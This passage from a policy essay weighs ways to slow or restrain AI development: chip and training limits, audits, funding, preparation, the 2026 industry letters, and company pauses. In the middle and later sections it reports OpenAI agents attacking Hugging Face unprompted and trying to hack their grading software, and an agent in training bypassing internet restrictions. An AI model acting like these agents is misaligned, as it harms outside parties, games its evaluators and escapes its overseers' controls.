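| Preparing to restrict later | Hide chips or abilities from the government | Very low | Low | Yes, but lost time is gone |

**Limits on chips and training** leave small experiments alone, which is both their main advantage and their main weakness. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue against banning new data centres in the United States alone. They write for ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. They expect that companies would respond by improving their algorithms, using the data centres they already have or building abroad. As evidence, they cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training a model equivalent to GPT-2 now costs about $73, compared with $43,000 originally. The cost has therefore fallen roughly 2.5-fold a year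 since 2019, but some of the saving came from better and cheaper chips.

Leahy and Alfour would prefer agreements that take effect only after enough countries have joined, so no country would have to stop first. Governments would still need inspectors to catch any country that joined and then cheated.

Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic if the law leaves a large safety margin and methods improve slowly, so the case for restricting research depends heavily on how fast methods improve.

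Licensing and audit rules for large developers would affect few researchers, but the definition of a large developer can go out of date quickly. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the governor's veto in 2024, DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency set and update the threshold.

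They oppose licences that require developers to prove a system safe before building it, but support reporting and outside audits. They estimate that the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. The rule would cost almost nothing, but it also wouldn't stop anyone from doing dangerous research. Audits can stop such research only if someone has the power to act on the findings.

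Critics of domestic rules worry about losing the lead to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* responds that such leads are too short to be worth much, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. It also argues that good rules often help innovation. But much of the research on whether rules help innovation concerns environmental rules, which a carmaker can meet by designing a cleaner engine. An AI company couldn't comply with a ban on more capable general models by designing them differently. The argument therefore supports audits well but research restrictions only weakly.

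**Public funding.** As an alternative to prohibition, McGinnis proposed that the US government fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not decide by itself to harm people. He thought officials knew too little to write clear requirements or even to define the goal well enough to offer a prize. Instead, panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose among proposals, as the National Institutes of Health does in medicine, and pick those that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked.

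McGinnis's view of friendly AI now looks optimistic. He hoped it would keep a head start in computing power and help people deal with more dangerous kinds. He expected AI to be indifferent to human welfare at worst, unless something went wrong in how people built it, and thought programmers could fix indifference by making AI take human values into account. Amodei cites an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked, and also tried to hack the software that was grading them. OpenAI already had strong reasons to make its systems obey instructions, so the problem is clearly harder than McGinnis expected.

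Nobody would need to evade a funding programme, and it would take nothing away from lawful researchers. But it wouldn't slow anyone down, and the projects McGinnis wanted to fund would make AI more capable. Funding would be more useful alongside a restriction. A delay only helps if people use the time to make AI safer, and a government could pay for safety work by some of the researchers who had lost their usual work.

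**Preparing to restrict later.** Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production | Developers defeat chip monitoring |
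| Training limits | Better algorithms, new approaches to AI | Distributed training, failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can run itself | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI, world politics changes | Company influence, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's own judgments, but the pattern is plausible, because a government can change its mind about inspections but can't make people forget an algorithm. He also thinks there may be no clear warning before restraint becomes impossible, since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it.

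Barnett recommends that governments start tracking AI chips now, require that new chips report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Barnett also recommends that they keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, fund research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and exchange information with rivals. None of this would stop AI research, though small companies and universities might resent having to rent.

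Winter and Bullock call their similar strategy "radical optionality". They think that AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that building a competent regulator takes years. They therefore want governments to spend almost any amount of money on preparing while avoiding measures that slow innovation. Governments would hire experts, test models, improve security at AI companies and protect employees who report serious dangers. California's law on frontier models specifically protects only employees whose job involves catastrophic risks, so Winter and Bullock want a broader federal law. They also suggest rules that take effect only after a specified event, such as a model showing a dangerous ability.

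Winter and Bullock oppose a ban partly because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also doubt that restricting research in democracies would make catastrophe less likely, since authoritarian states would almost certainly continue. That objection is much weaker against an agreement that includes China, but they dismiss such an agreement mainly as politically unrealistic.

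Critics might worry that a government with more power to regulate would use it too soon or abuse it. Winter and Bullock leave emergency powers out of their plan because of this risk. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials misused wartime powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

The two plans share many measures but differ on how safe it is to wait. Winter and Bullock want to delay restrictions until governments know more. Barnett's list suggests that some options disappear in the meantime, because he considers better algorithms almost impossible to reverse. Waiting is wise if the next few years will bring much information and little dangerous progress. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a three-year wait would use up a 27-fold safety margin. If it falls 60-fold a year, the same wait would use up a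 margin of more than 200,000-fold.

Preparation is the easiest of these policies to justify, because it requires little and would make every stricter policy work better. A research ban that is partly evaded is harder to justify by itself. It makes the most sense alongside limits on chips and training that both the United States and China enforce, because those limits would make it hard for a hidden group to use any better method it found. If just one country adopted the ban, it would bear most of the burden and gain only a short delay.

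### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter to Washington. The first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number had reached 1,224 when the blogger thezvi wrote about the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

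The letter says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The signatories asked governments to prepare, much as Barnett and Winter and Bullock do. According to Fortune (2026), they also wrote that the world doesn't yet have the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole.

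The letter is partly a response to competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that they may soon need to slow down, but that no company can risk doing it alone.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested that a more capable swarm could do enormous damage within six to twelve months. He believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies used them for safety research. By that standard, the delay from a partly evaded ban would be worth having in every case in the first table.

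Under Amodei's plan, which doesn't involve a ban, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he doesn't want China to overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips.

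*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for a law, including "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from taking over their own improvement completely. These limits would restrict a way of doing research, not just a product. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He said he didn't want authoritarian states to build it first, expected great benefits and believed companies could build it safely.

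thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts this last point without arguing for it, and that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself. Amodei also has a financial interest. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public, and that xAI, whose owner Elon Musk endorsed the essay, had raised $20 billion. Neither fact makes the warning false, but both companies had strong reasons to prefer a rule they could live with.

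Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse, but companies could still use unreleased models to develop better ones.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the reaction in China was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That reading isn't surprising, since Amodei called for cooperation while also supporting chip restrictions. China might respond better to an agreement that slowed both countries equally, but nobody seems to have offered one.

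On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It resembles the audit option but isn't legally binding, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation but not a fine.

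### What the pauses show

Companies also stopped some of their own work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

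The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced in September that it would also pause other training of its most capable models.

The US government has delayed releases too. Fortune reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials thought the model had similar abilities.

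These cases show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice, and that a government can hold back a model it has identified. That is good evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. But the companies chose when to start and end their own pauses, and they stopped because their systems were behaving dangerously. They would have much less reason to cooperate if a government banned research that seemed to be going well.

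The pauses are very weak evidence about evasion. A company has no reason to evade a pause that it designed for itself, and none of these pauses required other countries to stop anything. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether researchers continued to test new methods on a few chips. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, which is short compared with the lead of about seven months that American models have over Chinese ones. American companies could lose that lead if they stopped for a year while Chinese companies continued.
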